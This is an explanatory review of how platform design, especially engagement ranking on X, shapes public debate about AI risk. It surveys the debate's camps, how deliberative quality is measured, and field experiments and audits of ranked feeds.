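# How platform design affects public debate about AI risk

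## What good public argument about AI risk is and how it is measured

Public debate about AI risk is the argument over what harm AI could do and what governments, companies and ordinary users should do about it. Much of it happens on online platforms. A platform's design consists of its owners' decisions about which posts a reader sees first, who may write, and what moderators remove. Some people blame ranked feeds for making the debate shrill and shallow, while others expect the same people to argue in much the same way wherever they meet. To test either view, researchers need a definition of good argument and a way to measure it. They have reasonably good definitions, but their measurements are uneven because they can measure rudeness far better than reasoning.

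The term "AI risk" covers harm that is already happening, such as fraud and lost jobs, as well as catastrophe and human extinction. Speakers often do not specify which they mean, so two people can argue about AI risk while one is talking about biased software and the other about human extinction. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the phrase "AI safety" to "election integrity" because everyone claims to support both, but their meanings change with the speaker.

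### The camps

Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, mapped part of the debate. Brooks started from about 50 hand-picked X accounts, used data on who follows whom to find more, and kept about 740 influential ones. An AI model then summarised each account's views from a pool of about 400,000 posts, and Brooks sorted the summaries into five groups:

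- The "pragmatic safety establishment" expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) within five to ten years. It takes catastrophe seriously and relies on testing, institutions and regulation to prevent it.
- The "high P(doom)ers" think that building superintelligence kills everyone by default, and want an international moratorium. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.
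- The "frontier capability maximizers" want to build AGI by scaling up current methods, and treat safety as engineering to do along the way.
- The "open source democratizers" fear a few closed companies holding all the power, and want developers to publish their models.
- The "paradigm skeptics" doubt that current methods lead to AGI at all. They want more attention on present harms such as bias and the exploitation of workers.

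This is a map of a specialist circle. Brooks dropped organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, and the starting accounts were ones that Brooks already considered good. None of the five groups corresponds to the populist right, for example, which Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, treats as a camp of its own. Justen separates the "tech right" around the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who want fast development and little regulation, from a "MAGA base" around Steve Bannon that distrusts large technology companies and worries about jobs and children. (Justen works for a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and discloses this.)

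News organisations divide the debate in other ways. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a story from the agency AFP, describes two warring camps and a cautious middle. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, rejects the idea of two opposing sides and describes a range of competing voices instead. Its opening portraits include Bannon and Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on bias in AI. The number of camps therefore varies by source, and anyone who proposes to reward agreement "across camps" first has to decide what the camps are.

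### Why the subject is hard to debate

Even the most eminent experts disagree about AI risk, so a reader who wants to defer to experts has to choose which ones. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Hinton and Bengio led the warnings about AI after ChatGPT appeared, while eNCA notes that LeCun has spent years dismissing their fears of existential danger as overblown.

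There is also no track record to consult, because no AI catastrophe of the size in dispute has happened. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, repeat a point from earlier work on extinction, that people struggle to estimate the chances of unprecedented events. They also cite a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, whose median probability for an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Respondents from Asia expected this in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Those forecasts are now out of date, but the gap shows that the available evidence left room for people with similar training to disagree widely.

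Political loyalties give most people only limited guidance on AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI, and Justen lists Bannon, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren among its opponents. Brooks and Dupuis found some partisan polarization over AI late that year but called it "relatively mild" compared with more mainstream issues. Many people probably come to the subject without a party position to adopt, so good and bad arguments alike could persuade them.

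Critch and Krueger argue that bad public debate about AI risk adds to the risk. A society has to assess a danger collectively, through discussion, before it can deal with it, so a society that cannot discuss the danger properly is more likely to mishandle it. In their account, people stop listening if too many alarms turn out to be unreasonable, and the discussion gets worse if opinions on extinction from AI become tied to political ideologies, as opinions on climate change have. Secrecy about hazardous information and an association with science fiction can do similar damage.

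The argument rests on an analogy with climate change, and Critch and Krueger do not quantify the added risk. Its weakest step seems to be the one about politicisation, because politicians make the laws and anyone who wants regulation has to accept some politics. Politicisation is worrying when a person's party predicts which arguments they will accept. But the argument does not depend on thinking extinction likely, since false alarms are one of the failures it describes. It also counts against keeping quiet. Critch and Krueger cite work suggesting that climate scientists may have understated their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist.

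### What counts as a good discussion

Deliberative quality is how far participants in a discussion give reasons, answer each other's points and treat opponents with respect, and how far the discussion includes differing views. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses a very similar list: rationality, interactivity, civility and equality, where equality means that everyone has the same opportunity to take part.

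A discussion can have some of these qualities and lack others. In a forum thread where everyone expects AI to cause human extinction, the reasoning may be careful and the replies courteous, but only one view is represented. An open thread on X may include a wide range of views from people who don't respond to each other.

Productive disagreement is a more demanding standard, which requires that the parties find the premises on which they differ and be able to change their minds. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 2% and another at 40%. They make progress if they discover that they mainly disagree about whether developers would notice dangerous behaviour before releasing a model, even if neither changes their estimate. A transcript can show that they gave reasons, but a researcher usually has to ask them whether they privately changed their minds.

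Incivility and toxicity sound similar but measure different things. Incivility is rude or disrespectful language, and an uncivil comment may still contain an argument. Toxicity is a prediction of readers' reactions, made by a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier predicts whether readers would find a post so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they would leave the discussion. A post that insults nobody can therefore be labelled toxic if readers are likely to find it unreasonable enough to leave.

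Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other side. Someone who rates their own camp at 80 degrees on a "feeling thermometer" and the opposing camp at 25 has a gap of 55. This is separate from disagreement on issues. For example, the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and the network around Coefficient Giving both expect powerful AI soon and fear that it will end badly. Yet Justen describes open wounds and persistent online attacks between them. Affective polarization is also separate from segregated networks, in which people follow and answer only their own side, because someone can read the other side every day and still despise it. Brooks grouped accounts by their opinions, so the five groups don't show whether their members read one another.

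### The Discourse Quality Index

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) is the best-known instrument for scoring deliberation. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues built it for political debates and tried it on one in the British House of Commons (*Measuring Political Deliberation*, 2003). They took their criteria from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences, and that people should reach that acceptance by argument without coercion.

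A coder, meaning a trained person who applies written scoring rules, splits the debate into individual speeches and looks in each for a "demand", a proposal about what should or should not happen. Only the parts with a demand get scores. There are seven categories: whether the speaker could take part freely, how complete the justification is, whether it appeals to group interests or to the common good, three kinds of respect (for the groups a policy would help, for other people's demands and for counterarguments), and whether the speaker looks for a compromise. The scale for the completeness of a justification has four levels:

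- 0: the speaker says what should happen and gives no reason.
- 1: the speaker gives a reason but does not connect it to the demand, or only offers illustrations.
- 2: the speaker makes one complete link between the demand and a good or bad result.
- 3: the speaker gives at least two complete justifications.

Respect for other people's demands is scored from 0 to 2. A speech with only negative remarks about the demands gets 0, a speech with no explicit remarks either way gets 1, and a speech with at least one explicitly positive remark gets 2, even if its other remarks are negative.

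Some of these rules fit AI risk badly. A strict coder would skip "Superintelligence will probably kill us" because it is a forecast and contains no demand, yet much of the dispute is about what will happen, which comes before any question of policy. Steenbergen and colleagues also leave out sincerity, reasonably, because nobody can observe a speaker's true preferences. But accusations of insincerity are common in this debate. Accelerationists, in eNCA's account, call their opponents a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, and critics call Anthropic hypocritical for warning about a technology it sells. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) mentions two other instruments, a Listening Quality Index and an Online Deliberative Matrix, and the second tries to cover sincerity and empathy.

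The index also has no standard procedure for combining its categories into one score, as Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From DQI to C-DQI*. Bächtiger and Lindell, two political scientists who study deliberation, note that research has produced no threshold for high or low quality. A researcher can therefore report that one set of threads scored higher than another on justification, but has no agreed threshold for calling a debate good.

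### Scoring by people and by software

Human coding is slow, and its value depends on whether two coders who read the same comment give it the same score. The usual check is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, about 0.67 is the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions.

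Coders for *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality* used a University of Amsterdam codebook to annotate 3,862 YouTube and Twitter comments on clips from US television news and satire shows. Agreement between coders, measured by alpha, was 0.67 for incivility, 0.56 for interactivity (whether commenters engage with one another) and only 0.23 for rationality.

The raw figures look much less alarming, since coders gave the same answer on incivility 84% of the time and on rationality 70% of the time. But working backwards from the formula implies chance agreement of roughly 52% on incivility and 61% on rationality. Only about a fifth of the comments counted as rational, so two coders who mostly answer "no" will often match by chance. The project also had to set aside one of its three signs of rationality, the use of external evidence, because too few comments contained any for a reliability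 test.

Random scoring errors can hide real differences in any study of platform design that measures reasoning. If a new feed lowers incivility but rationality scores stay the same, the feed may have had no effect on reasoning, or the coders may have missed the effect.

Software makes scoring cheap, but the older methods are very crude. The Amsterdam project tested word lists that mark a comment as uncivil if it contains one listed word, so a commenter who quotes someone else's insult counts as rude. It measured interactivity by searching for the @ sign that Twitter users put before a name, and it tried measures of reading difficulty for rationality. Language models from 2024 did better but still made many mistakes. On the project's training comments, Meta's Llama 3.1 identified rational comments with an F1 score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the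 score.

Newer models have not removed the gap. Shizgal and colleagues had six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, score 100 committee transcripts from the Israeli parliament. The models agreed well on respect and civility, with an alpha of 0.79 under scoring rules that another model had drafted from the academic literature. On the level of justification, alpha was 0.20 under those rules and 0.08 under the original DQI. The set-up may explain part of this low agreement. The DQI scores one speech at a time, but these models scored blocks of up to 1,500 words in which the typical turn was ten words long, so a single score covered many speakers. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), which adapted the DQI to online chat and scored one message at a time, reports high consistency between two models and in a human check of 108 messages. Short units probably help.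 However, agreement between models does not prove that their scores are right, because models can share a mistake.

To measure toxicity, researchers have relied on Perspective API, a free Google service that scores any comment sent to it. Discourse, a forum software company that offers a Perspective plugin, quotes the service's explanation that its model learned from people's ratings of internet comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson about the infrastructure that research depends on. Anyone who repeats an older toxicity study in 2027 will need a different classifier, and may not be able to tell whether different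 results come from a change in the debate or from the new classifier.

### Four comments on extinction

Suppose someone argues on a forum that AI companies should keep building larger models. A civil reply might begin, "Your case for continuing is serious, but governments should halt the training of larger models." A rude reply might begin, "Only an idiot would continue. Governments should halt the training of larger models."

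Either reply can appear alone or with a reason added, which makes four comments. The reason is the same in both cases: "Developers can't yet check what goals a model has learned, so a stronger one could wipe us out before anyone noticed. A halt would give them time to learn how to check." The toxicity column is a prediction from the definition, and the other columns follow the coding rules above.

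| Comment | DQI justification (0–3) | DQI respect for the other person's demand (0–2) | Uncivil? | Reasoning present? | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil, with the reason | 2 | 2 | No | Yes | Low |
| Civil, no reason | 0 | 2 | No | No | Low |
| Rude, with the reason | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | High |
| Rude, no reason | 0 | 0 | Yes | No | High |

A toxicity score separates the first two comments from the last two, but it does not measure whether a comment gives a reason. If a platform hid toxic posts, readers would not see the rude comment that gives a reason but would still see the polite comment that gives none.

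The DQI records whether a comment gives a reason, but adding up the scores hides this. On these two scales, the polite, empty comment and the rude, reasoned one both total 2. Shizgal and colleagues convert every category to a common scale from 1 to 4 and take the average, which gives the empty comment 2.5 and the reasoned one 2. The complete index would probably widen the gap, because three of its seven categories measure respect and only one measures how well the speaker justifies the demand. Whether courtesy should outweigh reasons is a value judgement, and researchers who average the scores make it without having to argue for it. Researchers who study AI risk would do better to report the categories separately.

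None of the measures depends on whether the reason is true. A comment that called for faster training and gave one equally complete reason would get the same scores.

### What designers can change

Behrendt and colleagues conclude from the literature that deliberative quality depends strongly on platform design and on moderation. Five parts of the design matter most in the dispute over AI risk:

- Ranking decides which posts people see first. Engagement ranking orders posts by the clicks, replies, shares or viewing time that a system predicts for them. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In a custom feed, a user or third party writes the ranking rule and the reader chooses it. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other.
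- Voting lets members push posts up or down, as on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk since long before ChatGPT.
- Moderation covers removing posts, hiding them, warning their writers and suggesting other wording. Details matter here: in one study that Behrendt and colleagues review, automatic deletion of comments that broke the rules improved how users posted afterwards, and hiding such comments did not have the same effect.
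- Entry rules settle who may speak. A site can admit anyone with an email address or make newcomers prove themselves, and the organisers of a citizens' assembly can draw participants by lot.
- Ownership settles who can change all of the above. On X it is one company. On a federated platform such as Mastodon, independently run servers exchange posts under a shared protocol, and each server's operators set their own rules.

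The best evidence on the effects of any of these comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign real users to different conditions during ordinary use. Most of the strong experiments concern party politics. Studies of how people discuss AI are mostly observational and compare platforms with whatever members each has attracted. One example is the comparison of Bluesky and Truth Social that Brooks and Dupuis published alongside the five groups. Both sites drew people who had left Twitter for political reasons, so a difference in how they talk about AI could come from the members as easily as from the software.

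## The view that feeds ranked by engagement distort the debate

Critics of engagement ranking argue that it makes public debate look angrier and more extreme than the public is. They say that provocative posts get more reactions, the ranking formula makes posts with more reactions more visible, and readers end up with a false idea of what other people think. In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, Van Bavel (2026) recalls that a Facebook vice president described the site in 2020 as a mirror held up to society. Van Bavel, a social psychologist, once had similar hopes but now thinks the mirror distorts, because a small number of extreme users dominate discussion and everyone else mistakes their views for public opinion.

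If this holds for AI risk, someone who learns about the subject from X would see far more posts from people who call their opponents cultists or murderers than from people who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and want better testing. That reader might conclude that the whole subject is a quarrel between cranks.

The evidence for this view comes from audits, which compare the posts that different feeds show, and from experiments that change what people see. These studies cover party politics or social media in general, and none isolates posts about AI risk. Experiments have given mixed results on the separate question of whether a feed changes its readers' attitudes.

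### How X chooses what to show

X is a good example because people argue about AI there and the company has published much of the code for its default feed, "For You". Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the 2023 version, which began by gathering roughly 1,500 candidate posts for each request, about half of them from accounts the user followed. According to the description X released with new code in January 2026, the feed still draws candidates both from followed accounts and from elsewhere on the site.

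A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in various ways. Since the January release, the model has been a version of Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI. It makes about sixty predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the published code. These cover likes, replies, reposts, opened links and how many seconds the user will spend looking, as well as reactions that no author wants, such as muting, blocking and reporting.

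The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Predicting reactions is a forecasting problem, but the weights reflect the company's judgement of how much each reaction should count. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. In August 2026 X released a much larger part of its code, including the current weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Li and Gao note that a reply now has a weight of 5. A like still has a weight of 0.5, so a predicted reply now counts as much as ten predicted likes.

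X's main feed therefore still ranked posts by engagement in late 2026, though it put less emphasis on replies than before. The exact weights may not last, because platforms tend to adjust them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out after the 2023 release. The published code shows the weight of a reply, but it doesn't explain why X's model expects one post to get more replies than another. Gregor Wiedemann, who studies social media computationally, observed in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions contained explicit rules an outsider could read, whereas a trained model now controls the selection.

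The score determines the order of posts, which has a large effect on what people read. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40%. Participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choice. In this experiment, ranking directed people's attention but didn't make higher posts seem more trustworthy or better made.

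In the last step, authors notice which of their posts do well and write more like them. This step matters a great deal to the critics because it would mean that ranking changes what people post, and so affects even those who read a chronological feed. It is also the hardest step to test. Chan and colleagues cite research on users who suddenly became popular, who then posted more often and made their posts more like the ones that had brought them attention. This fits the theory, but users who suddenly become popular are unusual.

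### Two posts about extinction

Suppose two people post about extinction from AI on the same morning. One writes, "I think there is a real chance that advanced AI kills everyone, mainly because developers can't check what goals a model has learned. Here is the step in the argument I'm least sure of." The other writes, "If you still think AI is safe, you are either an idiot or on a lab's payroll." The numbers in this table, including the weights, are invented.

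| Reaction | Weight | Chance for the careful post | Chance for the insulting post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 8% | 4% |
| Repost | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Mute, block or report | −40 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The scores are:

- careful post: (1 × 0.08) + (2 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.01) − (40 × 0.001) = 0.18
- insulting post: (1 × 0.04) + (2 × 0.01) + (10 × 0.05) − (40 × 0.005) = 0.36

The insulting post ranks first, with twice the score, because it gets more replies. It gets half as many likes and reposts, and five times as many users would mute, block or report its author. Most of the replies might come from people furious about the insult, but the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a thoughtful one.

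The result depends heavily on the weights. With these probabilities, the careful post would rank first if a reply's weight were below 5.5. A cut like the one X made between 2023 and 2026 could therefore reverse the order of some pairs of posts, though nobody can say how many without X's real predictions.

Some evidence suggests that replies cause trouble in practice. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to each user, and correlated the two on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.30). But among those posts, the ones X was more likely to promote into For You tended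 to go against the user's values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a very slight match for Republicans.

Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to showed almost no such pattern. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and are then shown more of them. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on the project, told Stanford HAI (*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026) that platforms misread angry engagement as "a kind of desire for more of that kind of content". This feedback loop is still a conjecture. The project recorded 961 usable reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of reactions were replies, which would be about 65.

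Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, since the user has to read the post and compose something, and a like as a reflex. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 46% of the engagement with posts that linked to reliable news sites and 33% of the engagement with posts that linked to unreliable ones. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and simulated different formulas. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did reduce it.

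That gate would favour the insulting post in the example above, because its predicted reply rate is five times higher. A formula that is good at demoting unreliable news might do little to demote insults. Insults may be the bigger problem in a debate about AI extinction, since much of the argument is over forecasts that nobody can yet check.

### What the feeds contain

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of ranked and unranked feeds. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that the engagement-ranked timeline would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which timeline each came from. Because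 the chronological tweets reflect each user's own choice of accounts, the comparison shows what the algorithm added to that choice.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb. Among political tweets the difference was 0.75 SD. The ranked timeline was also more partisan and contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. After reading its tweets, people felt slightly worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and very slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). Labelling the same tweets separately with GPT-4 gave broadly similar results, so the pattern probably doesn't come from participants misreading the tone.

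These are fairly strong results about the content of one feed at one moment. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and X has since replaced its ranking model.

A later audit used AI agents in place of volunteers. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) created 1,120 X accounts and had GPT-4o run them. Each account had one of 14 invented personalities, based on census data and a survey of American political types. From November 5 to 28, 2024, every account was scheduled to browse the For You feed and the chronological Following feed four times a day. The agents saw more than 200,000 posts and could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

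| Type of post | Share of Following | Relative increase in For You | Implied share of For You |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 39.2% | about 5.4% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 32.3% | about 18.5% |
| Political | 38.0% | 14.2% | about 43.4% |

"Polarizing" here means that a post sets social groups against each other in moral terms. On average, a user would see about one toxic post in 18 instead of one in 26 (last column), a less dramatic change than the relative increases suggest. The share of toxic posts rose by 80% for left-leaning accounts but hardly changed for right-leaning ones.

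The agents never wrote replies, so the loop that Epstein and colleagues describe can't explain the increase unless other users' replies had already trained the model. But For You includes posts from strangers and Following doesn't, so part of the difference may come from the wider pool of posts and not from how X ranks them. The audit is also limited because its accounts were new and began browsing on the day of a presidential election.

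Audits of a live platform can't isolate the effect of a single rule. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site so that they could set the rules themselves. Participants chose one story from a ranked list and could then "highlight" it, as they might like or share a post. In the neutral version, everyone saw the same ranking, and only clicks counted towards a story's popularity. In the engagement-driven version, a click was worth 1 point and a click with a highlight was worth 101, and there were separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants.

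People with more extreme views highlighted stories more often, so their favourites climbed the list and more moderate people on the same side then clicked on them. As a result, people read more extreme stories, and the left and right moved further apart in what they read. The experiment changed the reward and the personalization together, and only simulations separated their effects. Still, it shows that a feed can become more extreme even if no individual user does, as long as the most extreme users highlight more often.

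Something similar could easily happen in a debate about AI if people who are certain of doom, or certain that it is nonsense, react more than everyone else. But the hostility that Milli and colleagues measured was between political sides, and attitudes to AI risk follow party lines only loosely. More importantly, none of these studies measured whether posts gave reasons, so while they show that engagement ranking makes feeds angrier, they don't show whether it also makes the arguments worse.

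### Why platforms keep toxic posts

If toxic posts drove people away, a company that wanted engagement would have good reason to hide them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether such posts do drive people away. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. It hid anything that at least three in ten human raters would probably have called toxic, which came to 7% of posts, comments and replies.

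People used the platforms a little less when toxic posts were removed from their feeds. An overall index of engagement fell by only 0.054 standard deviations, but time on Facebook fell by 9.2%. Participants saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, particularly other social media such as Reddit. If only one platform cleaned up its feed, it would probably lose some of its users' time to competitors. This gives companies a motive to tolerate toxic posts, although the experiment did not test changes to how the remaining posts were ranked.

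People in the treated group also wrote less toxic posts, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If toxicity spreads in this way, a feed full of insults about AI would lead its readers to insult each other. But *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, that found no such change in behaviour. People may behave differently among neighbours than on Twitter, where their audience is mostly strangers. Even so, the Nextdoor trials were several hundred times larger, and the case that toxicity spreads looks weaker than it did in 2025.

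### Do users choose these posts?

A defender of engagement ranking can reply that the feed gives people what they want. Nobody forces users to answer an insulting post, and in Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. On this view, critics blame the software for tastes they dislike in other people.

Milli and colleagues designed their audit partly to answer this objection. For each tweet, they asked participants whether they wanted to be shown others like it. Overall, participants valued the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they valued the political tweets the algorithm selected less, by 0.18 SD. The defence therefore holds up reasonably well for the feed as a whole but fails for political tweets, which matter most to public debate. Participants decided for themselves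 which tweets concerned a political or social issue, so it isn't clear whether they would have included posts about AI extinction.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that curiosity may lead people to engage with posts they don't want. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There were also signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts in future than to read neutral ones. Swearing without hatred had no such effect, and participants found it rather entertaining.

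Users also play a part in this. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment on an Indian platform that gave some users random posts instead of a personalized feed. These users shared 20% fewer toxic posts over a month, and the drop was 34% among those who had been most interested in such posts. But they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which suggests that the algorithm had not created all of the demand. People who had seen very little toxicity before saw more of it in the random feed, so personalization had been limiting their exposure.

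Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues had roughly twenty tweets for each person and picked the ten that the person said they valued most. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. Someone who fears extinction from AI might likewise ask to see fewer posts by accelerationists but keep all the jokes about them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally valued tweets by favouring those that weren't hostile towards the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

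## The view that people and campaigns matter more than design

When Twitter users were asked which tweets they valued, they still chose attacks on their political opponents. This suggests some of the hostility comes from the users themselves. On the view that people matter more than design, quarrelsome users and the networks they build would make debate hostile on almost any platform, and organised interests add to the hostility by paying for attacks or encouraging them. A new ranking formula would then change where insults appear without reducing their number.

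If people and campaigns matter more than design, people would argue about AI risk as bitterly on a chronological feed as they do on X, because the users who call each other cultists and shills would still be there. The supporting research consists of field experiments on Facebook and Instagram, studies of hostile people, and a simulation, all about politics in general or party politics. The best-documented AI case is an episode on X in September 2026, but the evidence is observational, so it can't separate the platform's effect from that of everything else that happened that month.

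### The 2020 election experiments

Around the US presidential election of 2020, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change what consenting users saw for three months. Three of their experiments matter most here:

- **Chronological feed.** Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. A random group got a chronological feed in place of the ranked one.
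- **No reshares.** For *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), much the same team removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds.
- **Fewer like-minded sources.** Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For a random group, they cut posts from sources that shared the user's politics by about a third.

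None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues also found no effect on the other attitudes they chose in advance, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The samples were large enough that the experiments would probably have missed only small effects.

However, these experiments measured readers' attitudes, and a debate can become less hostile without anyone's attitudes changing. Both the chronological feed and the cut in like-minded sources reduced the amount of uncivil content that people saw on Facebook. Design therefore affected the tone of what people read, although it didn't make them like the other party any better within three months.

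The experiments also couldn't test whether ranking changes what people write, as Milli and colleagues point out. Only the participants' feeds changed, so other people posting on Facebook had the same incentives as before. The comparison group, which kept the ranked feed, may also not have seen its ordinary version. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) note in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made emergency changes to this default feed around the election.

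The null results may not carry over to AI risk. By late 2020, most American voters had held opinions about the two parties for years. Far fewer people have a settled view of accelerationists or of those who expect extinction, so a feed might sway opinions about these groups more easily. The evidence is mixed in party politics too, since researchers who later experimented with X's feed found shifts in some opinions.

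### People who are hostile everywhere

A popular explanation for online rudeness is that human psychology is suited to face-to-face conversation, so people behave worse when they can't see each other. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2022) tested this in eight studies with 8,434 participants in total, using surveys in more than one country and behavioural experiments. If the explanation were right, many people who are polite in person would turn hostile online.

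Bor and Petersen found that people who were hostile in political discussions online were about equally hostile offline, and that they tended to be drawn to politics and have a strong drive for status. The survey evidence relies on self-reports, and some people may not notice that they are ruder online. Still, the findings are a good reason to doubt that the internet makes reasonable people hostile.

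Design may still matter. Bor and Petersen offer initial evidence that online discussions feel more hostile partly because hostile people are more visible there. That visibility depends heavily on design. If someone calls AI researchers murderers at a dinner party, only a few guests hear it, but on X the same remark can reach any stranger the ranking model predicts will reply. This research therefore fits the critique of engagement ranking fairly well, because the platform affects how many people see the hostility that users bring to it.

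### A platform of simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a very simple artificial platform to see whether the usual problems of social media would appear on it. It had 500 users, all played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Each user had a persona based on a survey of American voters, with traits such as age, income, religion and party. Over 10,000 steps, randomly selected users could write about a news story, repost something or follow another user. Their timelines had ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from strangers.

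Three familiar problems appeared:

- **Segregation.** Users mostly followed their own side. The usual index for this runs from −1, where every tie is within a group, to 1, where every tie crosses between groups. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, which implies that about 92% of follows stayed within the group.
- **Unequal attention.** The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts.
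- **An advantage for partisans.** More partisan users had slightly more followers. The correlation was only 0.11 on average, and in one run it was 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes that other researchers had proposed. Without any of them, the most-followed user had about 203 followers.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | 56 | Much more equal attention, but a larger advantage for partisans and no less segregation |
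| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Somewhat more equal attention |
| Boost posts from the other party | 188 | Little effect |
| Favour posts that score well on empathy and reasoning | 168 | A much smaller advantage for partisans and slightly less segregation, but slightly less equal attention overall |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting, little else |
| Hide user biographies | 192 | Little effect |

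The fourth change, which Larooij and Törnberg call "bridging", reduced segregation the most, but it only moved the index to −0.74, so about 87% of follows were still within the group. It relied on a classifier's scores for the text, so it didn't test bridging-based ranking, which depends on approval from people who usually disagree.

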